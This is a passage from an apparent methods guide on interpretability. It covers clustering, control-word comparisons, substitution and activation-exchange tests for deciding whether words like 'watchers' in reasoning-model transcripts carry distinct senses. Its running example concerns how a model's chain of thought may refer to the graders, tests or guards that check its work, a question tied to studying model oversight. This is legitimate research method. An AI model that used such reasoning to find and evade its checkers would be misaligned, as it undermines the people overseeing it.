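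Stability has no built-in null hypothesis either, and it depends on the algorithm. K-means will cut the unbroken line close to 6 nearly every time, so its two groups will be very stable even though they aren't real. With few occurrences, real groups can look unstable. The 15 distinct contexts of "marinade" give halves of seven and eight, and a rare sense may be missing from one of them. Stability is most useful for rejecting groups, because a split that disappears when a few occurrences change is not worth interpreting.

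### Which words divide cleanly

Ordinary words differ widely in how easily their uses divide into senses. *Word Sense Clustering and Clusterability* (McCarthy, Apidianaki and Erk, 2016) studied 45 English words in ten sentences each. For each sentence, people had suggested English substitutes for the word and, separately, Spanish translations. Other people had rated how similar the word's use was in each pair of sentences, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (the same).

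McCarthy and colleagues used the ratings to measure how easily each word's uses divide into groups. If the uses divide cleanly, raters should agree and rarely choose the middle of the scale (2 to 4). The researchers then tested whether clusterability measures computed from the substitutes or translations could predict these patterns in the ratings. One of the best measures was separability, which is Wₖ divided by Wₖ₋₁. A low value means that going from k−1 groups to k made the groups much tighter.

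| | "fire" | "solid" |
|---|---|---|
| Groups found | 2 | 2 |
| Separability, from English substitutes | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Ratings in the middle of the scale | 17% | 63% |
| Agreement between raters (correlation) | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Match between English and Spanish groupings (1 = identical) | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The uses of "fire" divide into two groups, shooting and dismissing someone, which have no substitutes in common. The uses of "solid" were also split into two groups, but these share substitutes such as "strong" and "firm", and the Spanish translations divide the sentences quite differently. The number of groups alone is therefore a poor guide, and across all the words it never predicted how easily a word divided. Separability, by contrast, had an average correlation of 0.57 with the share of middle ratings. That average comes from only three correlations, on sets of 10 to 29 words, and one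 was not statistically significant.

No single cut-off for separability works in every case. The unbroken line has no groups, yet it scores 600 / 2,400, or 0.25, which is better than "solid".

### Whether activations show it

McCarthy and colleagues needed people to supply the substitutes. In *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) asked whether BERT's activations contain the same information. They took 418 words with one sense and 418 with several, and calculated the average cosine similarity among ten occurrences of each word.

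Words with one sense had the highest average similarity at every layer. Words with several senses had lower similarity, even when all ten sentences used the same sense, and the lowest when the sentences covered as many senses as possible. For example, the vectors for "room" meaning a chamber would tend to vary more than those for "hotel". Low similarity among occurrences of "marinade" might therefore reflect the variety of contexts in which the word appeared during training rather than a mixture of senses in the analyst's sample.

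Word frequency also complicates the test, because common words tend to have more senses. A classifier using BERT's similarities correctly judged whether a word had several senses 79% of the time, while one using only the word's frequency did so 77% of the time. When Garí Soler and Apidianaki compared words of matched frequency, the differences in similarity shrank but remained.

They also repeated McCarthy and colleagues' test with 56 words. They grouped each word's BERT activations by average linkage and calculated the silhouette score, which had a correlation of 0.69 with agreement between raters. This was fairly close to the 0.80 they got by grouping the human similarity ratings. The BERT result is probably a little high, because it comes from the layer that did best on the same words. Still, the silhouette score can evidently be useful for ranking words against each other, though a single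 score means little.

Research on newer models has mostly addressed other questions. Scott and colleagues compared layers using only two sentences per word, too few to show whether many uses form groups, and Mosolova and colleagues took activations only from BERT. *Clusterability-Based Assessment of Potentially Noisy Views for Multi-View Clustering* (2026) adapts Silverman's test to compare how strongly the same items form groups under different sets of measurements. An analyst could try a similar method to compare a model's layers, after checking with the control words that it picks a sensible layer.

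### Control words as the yardstick

The most useful null hypothesis is that "watchers" behaves like a single-sense word from the same transcripts. Rejecting the hypothesis that its uses are evenly spread or form a single peak is much less informative, because differences in topic or task can also produce groups.

To test this hypothesis, the analyst could choose 19 single-sense control words, take the same number of occurrences of "watchers" and each control from the same tasks, and calculate the silhouette score of the best two-group split for each of the 20 words. If "watchers" is no different from the controls, it has a 1 in 20 chance of getting the highest score, so coming first would be significant at the usual 5% level. The same comparison works for separability or stability, but the analyst should choose one measure beforehand.

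Garí Soler and Apidianaki's results suggest that the comparison should include some words that have several senses but appear in only one, such as "match" when it always means the result of a text search. Otherwise, "watchers" might rank first just because the model has learned to use it in varied ways elsewhere.

Control words with two senses show how often the procedure detects a real split. If only 12 of 20 such words score higher than all the single-sense controls, the procedure misses 40% of real splits. An analyst who finds no split in "watchers" should also report this miss rate.

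### When similarity falls off smoothly

Sometimes every occurrence is similar to several others, but those at opposite ends of the range are very different. Average linkage then merges groups at steadily falling similarities, with no large drop to suggest where to stop. The analyst can divide the occurrences into two groups or five, but no number is better supported than the others.

Human ratings show that ordinary words often behave like this, at least in part. McCarthy and colleagues give the average ratings for "post":

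| Uses compared | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Two fence posts | 5.0 |
| A job and a fence post | 1.0 |
| The goal post in "moving the goal post" and a fence post | 3.0 |
| A border post and a fence post | 2.3 or 3.3, depending on the sentence |

The job sense of "post" is clearly separate, but a border post is somewhat like a fence post, and whether those two belong together depends on how similar uses must be to count as one sense. McCarthy and colleagues point out that some of a word's meanings can be distinct while others are intertwined, so a single yes or no on whether "post" divides into groups would leave out that difference.

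For "strong" and "raw", 73% of ratings were in the middle of the scale. These ratings don't necessarily mean that the raters were confused, since they could all agree that two uses deserve a 3. Dictionary senses don't always divide a word's uses better. McCarthy and colleagues describe earlier research in which, for some words, raters judged uses within the same broad sense to be less similar than uses from different senses.

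Raters could do the same for the 105 pairs of distinct "marinade" contexts. They would need a "cannot tell" option, because otherwise a 3 might mean either "somewhat similar" or "no idea". If most ratings fell in the middle, the analyst should describe the range by quoting passages from both ends and several points between, rather than count senses. Such ratings would not show whether the word is vague or has one broad meaning.

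### Comparing two samples

Even when the groups are real, the mix of senses may differ between tasks or checkpoints. One way to measure this difference is to pair each occurrence in one sample with each occurrence in the other and average 1 minus the cosine similarity over all the pairs. This average pairwise distance doesn't require sorting occurrences into groups, so it also works when similarity falls off smoothly.

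Suppose two occurrences are typically 0.2 apart if they share a sense and 0.8 apart if they don't. The early sample is 80% sense A and 20% sense B, and the late sample is 30% A and 70% B. A pair with one occurrence from each sample shares a sense with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, so the average distance is 0.38 × 0.2 + 0.62 × 0.8, or about 0.57.

The average distance between the early and late samples is hard to interpret alone, because a word with an unchanging 50–50 mix would score 0.50. Subtracting the average distance within samples corrects for this. The distances are about 0.39 within the early sample and 0.45 within the late one, which average 0.42. The subtraction leaves 0.15, compared with 0 for a word whose mix hasn't changed.

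If the senses are well separated, the analyst can compare their proportions directly with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)] / 2.

P and Q are the two mixes, M is their average, and H is entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain the sense of a random occurrence is. Entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the senses, where p is each sense's share. In the example, M is 55% A and 45% B. The entropies are 0.993 for M, 0.722 for P and 0.881 for Q. The average for P and Q is 0.802, so the divergence is 0.993 − 0.802, or about 0.19 bits. The divergence ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for samples with no senses in common.

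The analyst has to pool the two samples before grouping the occurrences, so that "sense A" means the same thing in both. Small samples from the same mix will differ by chance, and the number of groups affects how much. With ten occurrences per sample and seven groups of equal size, chance alone produces a divergence of roughly 0.2 bits, about as much as the real change in the example.

A permutation test shows whether a difference between checkpoints is larger than chance would produce. The analyst pools the occurrences, randomly reassigns them to "early" and "late" many times, and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. With ten occurrences per checkpoint, about 7% of shuffles would produce a difference at least as large as a change from 8 A and 2 B to 3 A and 7 B. With 50 per checkpoint and the same proportions, fewer than one in 10,000 would. Occurrences from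 the same run aren't independent, so the analyst should shuffle whole runs when a run contains several.

Researchers also look for changes in the meanings of ordinary words over time, and Liétard and colleagues cite two 2020 studies that did this with groups of activations. But success on historical text would not show that the same methods work between checkpoints. An analyst can run one model on texts from different decades, whereas each checkpoint is a different model and may represent even an unchanged word differently. Running a single checkpoint on both sets of transcripts avoids this problem, though that checkpoint may not process the word as the other one did. Control words also help. If the activations for "spreadsheet" have shifted as much as those for "watchers", the shift is not evidence that the use of "watchers" in particular has changed.

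### Why finding one group does not prove one meaning

A test may find only one group because the second sense is rare, because its vectors overlap with those of the first, or because the analyst chose the wrong layer. Overlap is a known problem even for ordinary words. Liétard and colleagues cite a review reporting that models can detect that a word has several senses even when their vectors for those senses overlap.

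The analyst can find out what the test would have missed by repeating the earlier simulation of a rare sense with different proportions. Suppose the procedure finds both senses of "match" in 18 of 20 trials when the mix is 80–20, but in only 4 of 20 when it is 95–5. Finding one group for "watchers" is then fairly good evidence against a common second sense that is as distinct as the senses of "match" are. It is hardly any evidence against a rare second sense, or against two senses as close as "human reviewers" and "automated tests".

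## Telling a change of meaning from a change of context

A word's vectors may fall into clearly separate groups because its contexts differ, even when its meaning stays the same. "Thermometer" means an instrument for measuring temperature in both a cookbook and a chemistry manual, but the cookbook has phrases like "roast the lamb until the thermometer" and the manual "heat the ethanol until the thermometer". Activations mix in information from earlier words, so the cookbook's vectors will partly reflect the lamb and the manual's the ethanol. With enough examples, the vectors could form one group for each text, and these groups could pass the gap statistic and the dip test.

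"Watchers" could split in the same way between coding tasks and games, even if it means "whoever checks this" in both.

### What else separates vectors

In *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022) looked for changes of meaning in American texts from the 1960s to the 2000s. They used ELMo, an older model that reads in both directions, and scored how far the vectors of 690 words moved from each decade to the next. None of the ten highest scores clearly reflected a word gaining or losing a sense.

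"Mg" scored 0.791 for the 1990s because recipes containing "mg cholesterol" appear in the collection from that decade. A small group of 27 sentences containing "indirectly" came entirely from one text about executives' shareholdings. "Cell" did gain a new sense in the 2000s, "mobile phone", and its vectors formed a new group, but its score for that change was 0.695, slightly below the average for all the words.

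One high score did reflect a change of reference. "Banish" formed its own group in the 1990s because it was the surname of a character in a novel. Reading a few passages distinguished this case from "mg", which the score alone could not do.

Grammar also affects a word's vectors. The vectors for "phone" formed the same three groups in every decade, depending on whether the word was the subject of a sentence ("the phone rang"), the object ("grabbed the phone") or part of a compound ("phone number"). A model that reads left to right can reflect a word's grammatical role only as far as the earlier text reveals it.

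Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, measured several of these influences together. They grouped BERT's vectors for words whose uses people had already sorted by meaning, then calculated the adjusted Rand index between the groups and other features of each sentence. These are the English results:

| Feature compared with the groups | Layer 1 | Layer 12 | Layer 12, with the word in its dictionary form |
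|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, as sorted by people | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Word form, such as singular or plural | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Older or newer collection of texts | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Position in the sentence | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Even in the top layer, the groups matched word form much better than meaning. Replacing every form of the word with its dictionary form removed most of word form's influence and made the groups match meaning better.

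Position had little effect here, but it can matter when a word starts a sentence. Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Lost in Context?*, used the similarity of BERT's vectors to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The judgements were right 67.9% of the time for words in other positions, but only 53.5% of the time when the word came first in both sentences, because its two vectors were too alike. Putting quotation marks around each sentence raised the 53.5% to 61.9%. Uses with the same sense were also less similar in long sentences than in short ones. Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019), in *What do you mean, BERT?*, found that BERT's vectors partly depended on the position of the sentence itself, which has nothing to do with meaning.

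These effects may be larger or smaller in a current model reading its own transcripts. An analyst should still record the form, grammatical role and position of each occurrence, since any of them could explain a split.

### Putting a control word in the same contexts

The main way to tell a change of meaning from a change of context is to measure how much separation the contexts produce by themselves. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether "watchers" means something different in coding tasks than in games.

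1. Collect passages containing "watchers" from both kinds of task and record the vectors.
2. Copy the passages, replace "watchers" with a control word that has one sense, such as "reviewers", and record the vectors at the same places.
3. For each word, subtract the average cosine distance within tasks from the average distance between them, as with the early and late samples in the previous section. The result is the word's separation.
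4. Subtract the control word's separation from that of "watchers".

Here are some invented results:

| Word | Different tasks | Same task | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "watchers" | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| "reviewers", in the same passages | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The separation for "watchers" exceeds the control word's by 0.18 − 0.12 = 0.06. The contexts would produce two-thirds of the separation even if the word's meaning didn't change, and only the remaining third might reflect a change in meaning. A single control word could be unusual, so the analyst should repeat the comparison with the 19 control words suggested in the previous section and check whether "watchers" still has the largest separation.

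Subtraction assumes that a change of context moves both words by about the same amount. Suppose instead that the distances for "watchers" were 0.51 between tasks and 0.33 within them. The separation would still be 0.18, but the ratio would be about 1.55, the same as for "reviewers" (0.34 / 0.22). "Watchers" would then be more variable both within and between tasks, and the excess would be poor evidence of a second sense.

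The direction of the shift can also suggest how the meaning changed. Suppose the average vector for "reviewers" moves from (2, 1) in coding tasks to (5, 1) in games, a shift of (3, 0), while "watchers" moves from (1, 2) to (4, 4), a shift of (3, 2). Subtracting the first shift from the second leaves (0, 2), the part specific to "watchers". If that points from "graders" towards "guards", "watchers" may mean something closer to guards in games.

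The choice of control word can bias the result either way. *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements* (2024) uses a similar substitution to compare a word's vector with its replacement's in the same sentence. The less plausible the replacement, the further apart the two vectors were. The paper attributes this to models relying on what they learned about the replacement in training. The vector of an implausible control word may therefore change too little with context, which would make the excess for "watchers" look too large.

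With a very plausible control, the subtraction can instead remove part of a real difference. If a game has established that the villagers on the wall keep watch, the model may treat "reviewers" in that passage as a name for those villagers. The control's vectors then separate for the same reason as those of "watchers". A positive excess is therefore more informative than one near zero. The analyst can also compare the results with natural occurrences of "reviewers" in both kinds of task, which avoid the awkwardness of substitution but don't match the passages as closely.

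### Predicting the groups from the topic

A second check is how well the topic alone predicts an occurrence's group. Suppose there are 50 occurrences from coding tasks and 50 from games. One group contains 45 of the coding occurrences and 5 from games, and the other contains the rest. Someone who knew only the topic could guess the right group 90% of the time, and the adjusted Rand index between topic and group is about 0.64.

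This doesn't prove that the groups are merely topics, because a word's senses can also vary with topic, as those of "mouse" do. Laicher and colleagues therefore also measured how well each feature matched the senses that people had assigned. If labellers judged that 30 of the 50 coding uses meant graders, compared with 20 of the 50 game uses, the index between task and meaning would be only about 0.03. The groups would then match the task far more closely than the meaning does. If that index were also about 0.64, the check would be inconclusive.

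The program that predicts each occurrence's group should use a broad label, such as the name of the task, rather than all the surrounding words. Readers also use those words to work out the meaning, so a program that used them could predict the groups well even if the groups were real senses of the word.

### Comparing occurrences within one task

The third check is to hold the task fixed. If some uses of "watchers" in coding tasks seem to mean graders and others seem to mean onlookers, the analyst can see whether the vectors for the two groups separate. A difference in topic can't easily explain such a split, but differences in grammar or position still could, so it helps to compare uses that have the same grammatical role and come from similar points in the transcript.

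If the groups disappear when each task is examined separately, they were probably due to context. This check is impossible when each task contains only one of the supposed senses, and it leaves fewer occurrences to compare.

Some words vary so much in use that any two samples look different. Kutuzov and colleagues found that "progressive" had a high score for change between every pair of decades, although its uses from all five decades were spread evenly over the same region. They suggest comparing random subsets from the same period. For "watchers", the analyst could randomly split the occurrences from one task in half. If the halves are as far apart as two different tasks, the distance between tasks is very weak evidence that the meaning changed.

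### A model working out what a word means

Vectors can also change within a single transcript while the meaning stays the same. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) studies this in QwQ-32B, an open model that writes long chains of thought.

Researchers gave a language model puzzles from Blocksworld, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks using four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. In a version called Mystery Blocksworld, unrelated words replace the names of the actions and the descriptions of the blocks. For example, "attack" might mean picking up a block from the table. The prompt gives the rules for each action, so the model can work out what "attack" means, but it has to ignore the word's usual meaning.

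Kharlapenko and colleagues used 300 puzzles, each under 15 different sets of names. QwQ solved 96% of them with the ordinary names. With misleading names, its accuracy depended heavily on which ones they were:

| Pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Solved |
|---|---|
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
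| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |

A set of random strings did even better, at 65%, but only because QwQ recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld. Kharlapenko and colleagues excluded that set from their analysis of the vectors.

They suggest that names from a single subject, such as gardening, are harder to detach from their usual meanings. The pattern isn't perfect, since a set of cooking terms they tried later ("chop", "serve", "season" and "taste") reached 27%, slightly more than the 25% for the unrelated words "swim", "fire", "deduct" and "respond".

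The researchers computed a vector for each name at regular points in the reasoning. They averaged the name's activations over many transcripts, then subtracted the average for all the actions in the same set, which left what distinguished each action from the others. Vectors for different names of the same action grew more similar until about 7,000 tokens into the reasoning, when their similarity levelled off, while vectors for different actions moved apart. For example, "attack" and "illuminate", which both meant picking up a block, came to have similar vectors.

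Successful solutions typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens, so the vectors kept changing for a large part of the transcript, even though the rules fixed the meaning of "attack" from the start. The model QwQ was trained from showed nearly the same change, slightly more slowly, when it read QwQ's transcripts. This suggests the change comes mainly from reading a long text about the puzzle and doesn't depend on special training in reasoning.

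### Whether the changed vectors help

Kharlapenko and colleagues also tested whether these changes help the model solve puzzles. They took the vectors reached after 7,000 tokens in solved puzzles and mixed them into the activations for the same names much earlier in other puzzles, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500:

new activation = ⅔ × old activation + ⅓ × later vector.

They then rescaled the result to the length of the old activation. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across 14 sets of names.

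| Layer | Vectors from the same set of names | Vectors averaged across sets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.57 | +1.79 |
| 30 | +0.64 | +1.36 |
| 40 | +0.57 | +1.43 |
| 50 | +0.36 | +0.93 |

Random vectors at layer 20 lowered accuracy by 0.36 points. The averaged vectors did better at every layer, as expected if they capture what an action does and leave out the associations of its name. But the effects are small. Only three of the eight were significant at the 5% level, and even the lowest p-value, 0.021, would not be significant after correcting for eight tests. The largest gain for any one set of names was 11 points, at the best of four layers.

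Subtracting the adapted vectors lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones, which is somewhat stronger evidence that QwQ uses the adapted vectors. In another experiment, Kharlapenko and colleagues replaced the activations for the names entirely. Vectors matched to the right actions worked better than shuffled ones, but QwQ kept reasonable accuracy even when every action had the same vector. In a smaller run, mixing in vectors that belonged to the wrong actions also helped in the later layers. They only partly explain this result.

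There is therefore much better evidence that the vectors change than that the change helps, and only the first claim matters for grouping occurrences.

### Words that the prompt rearranges

The method builds on a simpler experiment by Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025). They arranged unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", on a grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B only a long list of the words, made by repeatedly moving from one square to a neighbouring one. With enough of the list in the prompt, the words' average vectors formed a grid too. When they arranged the words in a ring instead, the vectors for "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as expected for two fruits, but on opposite sides of the ring by layer 26.

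A word's ordinary meaning may remain in a model's vectors when the word takes on a new one. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a new order, the two directions in which the vectors varied most still showed the usual order, and the next two showed the new one. An analyst who reduced the vectors for "marinade" to their two main directions might similarly see the word's ordinary associations and miss its use in the transcript.

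In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues repeated the grid experiment with newer open models and found the same rearrangement. They then followed the list with a few examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two squares below it. The models mostly failed to apply the rule, and the words' vectors reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the list. A word's vectors can therefore move back towards their earlier values when the surrounding text changes, even within one prompt.

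The directions an analyst measures along may also change in meaning. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction in Gemma 3's activations that separated true from false answers. After a conversation in which a model claimed to be conscious, the direction still worked for general science questions but gave reversed results for questions such as whether the model had subjective experiences. A direction from "guards" to "graders" taken from the start of a transcript might likewise be misleading by the end. It is safer to take both control words from the same part of the transcript as the occurrences being compared.

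### When early and late occurrences differ

Suppose an analyst samples "watchers" once from the first 1,000 tokens of each transcript and once from after token 10,000, and the vectors form an early group and a late group. The word might have changed meaning, or the model might have gradually developed a single meaning over the transcript. Sampling only the two ends makes a gradual change look like a clean split, so the analyst should first add occurrences from the middle.

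If a model is working out a word's meaning, the word's vectors should move mostly in one direction and then settle, as QwQ's did. If "watchers" has two senses, its vectors are more likely to switch back and forth as the context changes, including late in the transcript. A one-way movement could still come from a change of topic, such as a shift from writing code to concerns about who will check it. Labelling the early and late passages and measuring how far a control word moves between the same two points both help to separate these cases.

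QwQ's situation also differs from that of o3 or GPT-5. QwQ had to learn a new meaning for "attack" from each prompt, whereas GPT-5 seems to have picked up its odd use of "marinade" in training, so it may not need to work out the meaning each time. A model may still need to work out who, if anyone, the watchers are in the task at hand.

### One group with many referents

The opposite mistake is to treat one tight group of vectors as evidence that a word has one referent. A role term has one sense, so its vectors are likely to be similar wherever it appears, even when it refers to different things. In "the output then goes to the watchers", "watchers" may have nearly the same vector in every coding task, although it refers to hidden tests in one task and a review board in another. QwQ's results make this more plausible, since even different words came to have similar vectors when they played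 the same role in the puzzle.

People who link mentions of the same event across news stories face a similar problem. *Realistic Evaluation Principles for Cross-document Coreference Resolution* (2021) describes stories about Barack Obama's appointments in which "name" refers to two different events, while "nominated" and "approached" refer to the same one. So similar wording is a poor guide to whether two passages are about the same event.

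Activations do contain some information about individuals. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) found that models link each thing to its properties, such as a square to green and a circle to blue, by adding matching vectors to the thing and its properties. But these vectors may not identify the same individual in another text. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports that part of the activation mainly encodes the order in which things appear in the text, and that models use this part to match things with their properties.

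Suppose one transcript introduces a review board and then a test suite, and another introduces them in the opposite order. In the part of the activation that encodes order of mention, the board in the first transcript would resemble the test suite in the second. An analyst who grouped occurrences from both transcripts could end up with one group for things mentioned first and another for things mentioned second, and mistake the two groups for two referents.

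The analyst therefore has to read how each task was set up to find what the word refers to. Of 60 occurrences in one tight group, 25 might refer to hidden tests and 20 to a review board, while the other 15 might come from tasks that had no checker.

Vectors can help answer the narrower question of whether the model distinguishes two checkers when both are present. The analyst could take tasks with both a review board and a scoring program, vary which one the prompt mentions first, and see whether the vectors for "watchers" separate according to which checker labellers think the word refers to. If they do, the model was probably distinguishing the two at that point. Even if they don't, the distinction may be present at another token or layer.

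## Checking the groups by changing the text or the activations

The vectors for "watchers" might fall into two real groups even if the difference has no effect on what the model writes. The groups are better evidence of separate senses if the model behaves differently depending on which group a use belongs to. To test this, an analyst can change the word or its activation and see whether the model responds as it should if the proposed senses are right. The examples below gloss the first group as "graders" and the second as "guards".

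### Replacing the word with a gloss

The simplest test changes only the text.

1. Take a passage from the first group and record the model's probabilities for the next token after "watchers".
2. Replace "watchers" with "graders", the gloss for its own group, and record the probabilities again.
3. Do the same with "guards", the gloss for the other group.
4. Compare how far each replacement moved the probabilities.

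The usual measure of this movement is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(P, Q) = sum of p × ln(p / q) over all possible next tokens.

Here p is a token's probability with the original word and q is its probability with the gloss. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical, and its unit is the nat. Suppose that only three words can follow "My answer gets its score from the watchers, who will":

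| Next word | "watchers" | "graders" | "guards" |
|---|---|---|---|
| check | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| see | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| stop | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

For "graders", the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1), or about 0.03 nats. For "guards", it is about 0.90 nats, so "graders" is a much closer match in this passage. Swapping P and Q can change the result, so the analyst should always put the original word first.

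The token right after "watchers" may well be a comma whatever the word means, so it is better to average the divergence over the next ten or so tokens of the original text. Including many more tokens adds little, because the later text often makes clear who the watchers are.

The analyst then repeats the test on passages from both groups. These averages are invented:

| | Replaced with "graders" | Replaced with "guards" |
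|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Second group | 0.52 | 0.20 |

The wrong gloss moves the probabilities further in both groups, by 0.36 and 0.32 nats. If "graders" had moved them less in both, it might be a better gloss for the word everywhere.

This still doesn't prove that "watchers" has two senses, because the model would give an odd sentence like "My answer gets its score from the guards" a low probability even if "watchers" had a single broad sense. The analyst should therefore put a single-sense control word, such as "reviewers", into the same passages and replace the control word with each gloss too. If the wrong gloss is worse by an average of 0.25 nats for "reviewers" and 0.34 nats for "watchers", only the difference of 0.09 nats might be due to the meaning of "watchers".

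It also helps to try one broad gloss, such as "checkers", in both groups. If the broad gloss changes the probabilities no more than each group's own gloss does, one sense is enough to explain the results.

### Testing definitions of words with known meanings

It is hard to know how well the substitution test works, because hardly anyone can say whether a gloss for "watchers" is right. Words that researchers have taught to a model don't have this problem. The position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposed training new words, and Hewitt and colleagues developed the idea in the Gemma experiments mentioned earlier.

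They chose seven behaviours, such as flattering the user or answering in one sentence. For each behaviour, a stronger model wrote three answers with that behaviour to each of 700 questions. They added "Give me a ___ answer" to each question, with a new word in the gap. The new word's vector started as a copy of an ordinary word's, and training adjusted it to make the desired answers more likely and Gemma's normal answers less likely.

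Next, they put twelve questions about the word to Gemma, such as what kind of responses it described. Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the replies into one instruction. Hewitt and colleagues used this instruction in place of the word and measured how much of the intended change it produced:

share of the gap closed = (result − normal) / (training examples − normal).

The training examples for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2 sentences, so the drop from 42.9 to 15.8 sentences in the earlier "lack" example closes 65% of the gap (27.1 of 41.7 sentences).

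| Behaviour | New word | Gemma's long definition | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |

The 127% result shows that a definition can pass the test without being right. The training answers for that word were factually wrong, but Gemma's definition called for things like a random string of characters, misspellings and incomplete sentences. The scorer measured only how wrong the answers were, so gibberish scored very well. For the same reason, an analyst testing a gloss for "watchers" should look at several effects of the word.

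The synonyms also seem to reflect each word's starting vector. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact" and "precise". The words for wrong answers and for using "like" both started as "single", and Gemma offered "small" and "tiny" for one and "solitary" and "lone" for the other. Similarly, a model asked about "marinade" might give an answer about cooking, regardless of how training has changed its use of the word. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that a model sometimes answered such questions with new words it made up.

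A trained word may also work in one version of a model but not in another. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares a new word with an English label for the same trait in models before any fine-tuning. The label raised the log-odds of a reckless answer over a matched alternative by 4 to 14 nats, multiplying the odds by at least 55. The new word added 0.6 to 1.6 nats in Qwen and nothing in Gemma. In OLMo, every one-word prompt, including "thing", had a similar effect. So the analyst should test glosses on the checkpoint that generated the transcripts and include neutral words as controls.

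An analyst can use trained words to calibrate the whole procedure, from collecting occurrences to testing the groups. For example, the analyst could train a model to treat one word as a request for short answers in both coding and games, and another as a request for short answers in coding but flattery in games. If the procedure splits the first word or fails to split the second, its result for "watchers" is weak evidence.

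The training should use varied sentences. Five of Hewitt and colleagues' words closed an average of 101% of the gap in the phrase they were trained with, but only 75% across a wider set of phrasings. Training on several phrasings raised the second figure to 96%. Even then, the new words are an imperfect match for "watchers", because Gemma could process them as input but couldn't output them, and because they described styles of answer, while "watchers" may refer to people or programs.

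### Exchanging activations between groups

A second test leaves the text alone and changes the activation at the word.

1. Choose a layer, and average the activations of each group using half of its occurrences.
2. Take a passage from the other half of the first group. When the model reaches "watchers", replace the activation with the second group's average.
3. Let the model continue the passage many times.
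4. Ask readers who don't know which passages were changed whether each continuation is about graders, guards or neither.

If the glosses are right, the exchange should produce more text about guards. The reverse exchange should produce more about graders.

An average is usually shorter than the vectors being averaged, because their differences partly cancel. In the earlier six-passage example, each vector had length 5, but the first group's average, (4, 2.33), has length 4.6. Real activations can differ in thousands of directions, so their average may shrink much more, and the analyst should scale it back up to a normal length.

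A gentler method adds the second group's average minus the first's, which preserves whatever else is particular to the passage. The second group's average was (−4, 0.33), so the difference is (−8, −2), and passage A moves from (5, 0) to (−3, −2).

One useful control is to substitute the average activation of the word's own group, which shows how much harm averaging does by itself. Another is to shuffle the occurrences into two random groups and swap their averages.

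The exchange may have little effect even when the two senses really differ, because the model can still infer from the earlier words "my answer gets its score from" that the passage is about grading. The test works best on passages whose other words would fit either a grader or a guard.

Scott and colleagues ran an exchange test on ordinary words, using 66 to 86 pairs of sentences per model for words with unrelated meanings. They measured success with a ratio:

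KL(after exchange, original) / KL(after exchange, source).

Suppose the probabilities for "check", "see" and "stop" are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the original passage, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the source passage, which supplied the new activation. If swapping in that activation changes the original probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the ratio of the new prediction's distance from the original to its distance from the source is 0.58 / 0.05, or about 12. A ratio above 1 means the prediction is now closer to the source than to the original.

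Scott and colleagues conclude that activations in late layers determine the model's predictions, even though activations for a word's two senses are more similar there. But one of their pairs is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The same four words come before "bank" in both sentences, so the activations at "bank" are identical and swapping them would change nothing. Swapping activations at the last word would change the prediction, but in the final layer this is guaranteed, because those activations alone determine the next token. Pairs like this can't show that the activation at an ambiguous word carries its sense. To test "watchers", the analyst should put the relevant context before the word and measure the effect at later tokens.

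*Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (2026) has a result closer to what an analyst needs. Its method, ACROS, represents a word as a sum of contributions from different senses. The experiment strengthened one contribution and then prompted the model for a suitable substitute for the word. For "article", for example, people had suggested "story", "piece", "report" and "item". Across 5,161 cases, strengthening the right sense made the model more likely to choose the substitutes people had suggested, while random changes did little better than chance.

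### Why large changes can mislead

A big enough change to an activation will alter a model's output, even if the change has nothing to do with meaning. The model learned to process activations that normally arise from text. If an analyst pushes an activation far outside that range, later layers may respond in ways they never would otherwise. A continuation about guards might then be no more informative than any other strange continuation.

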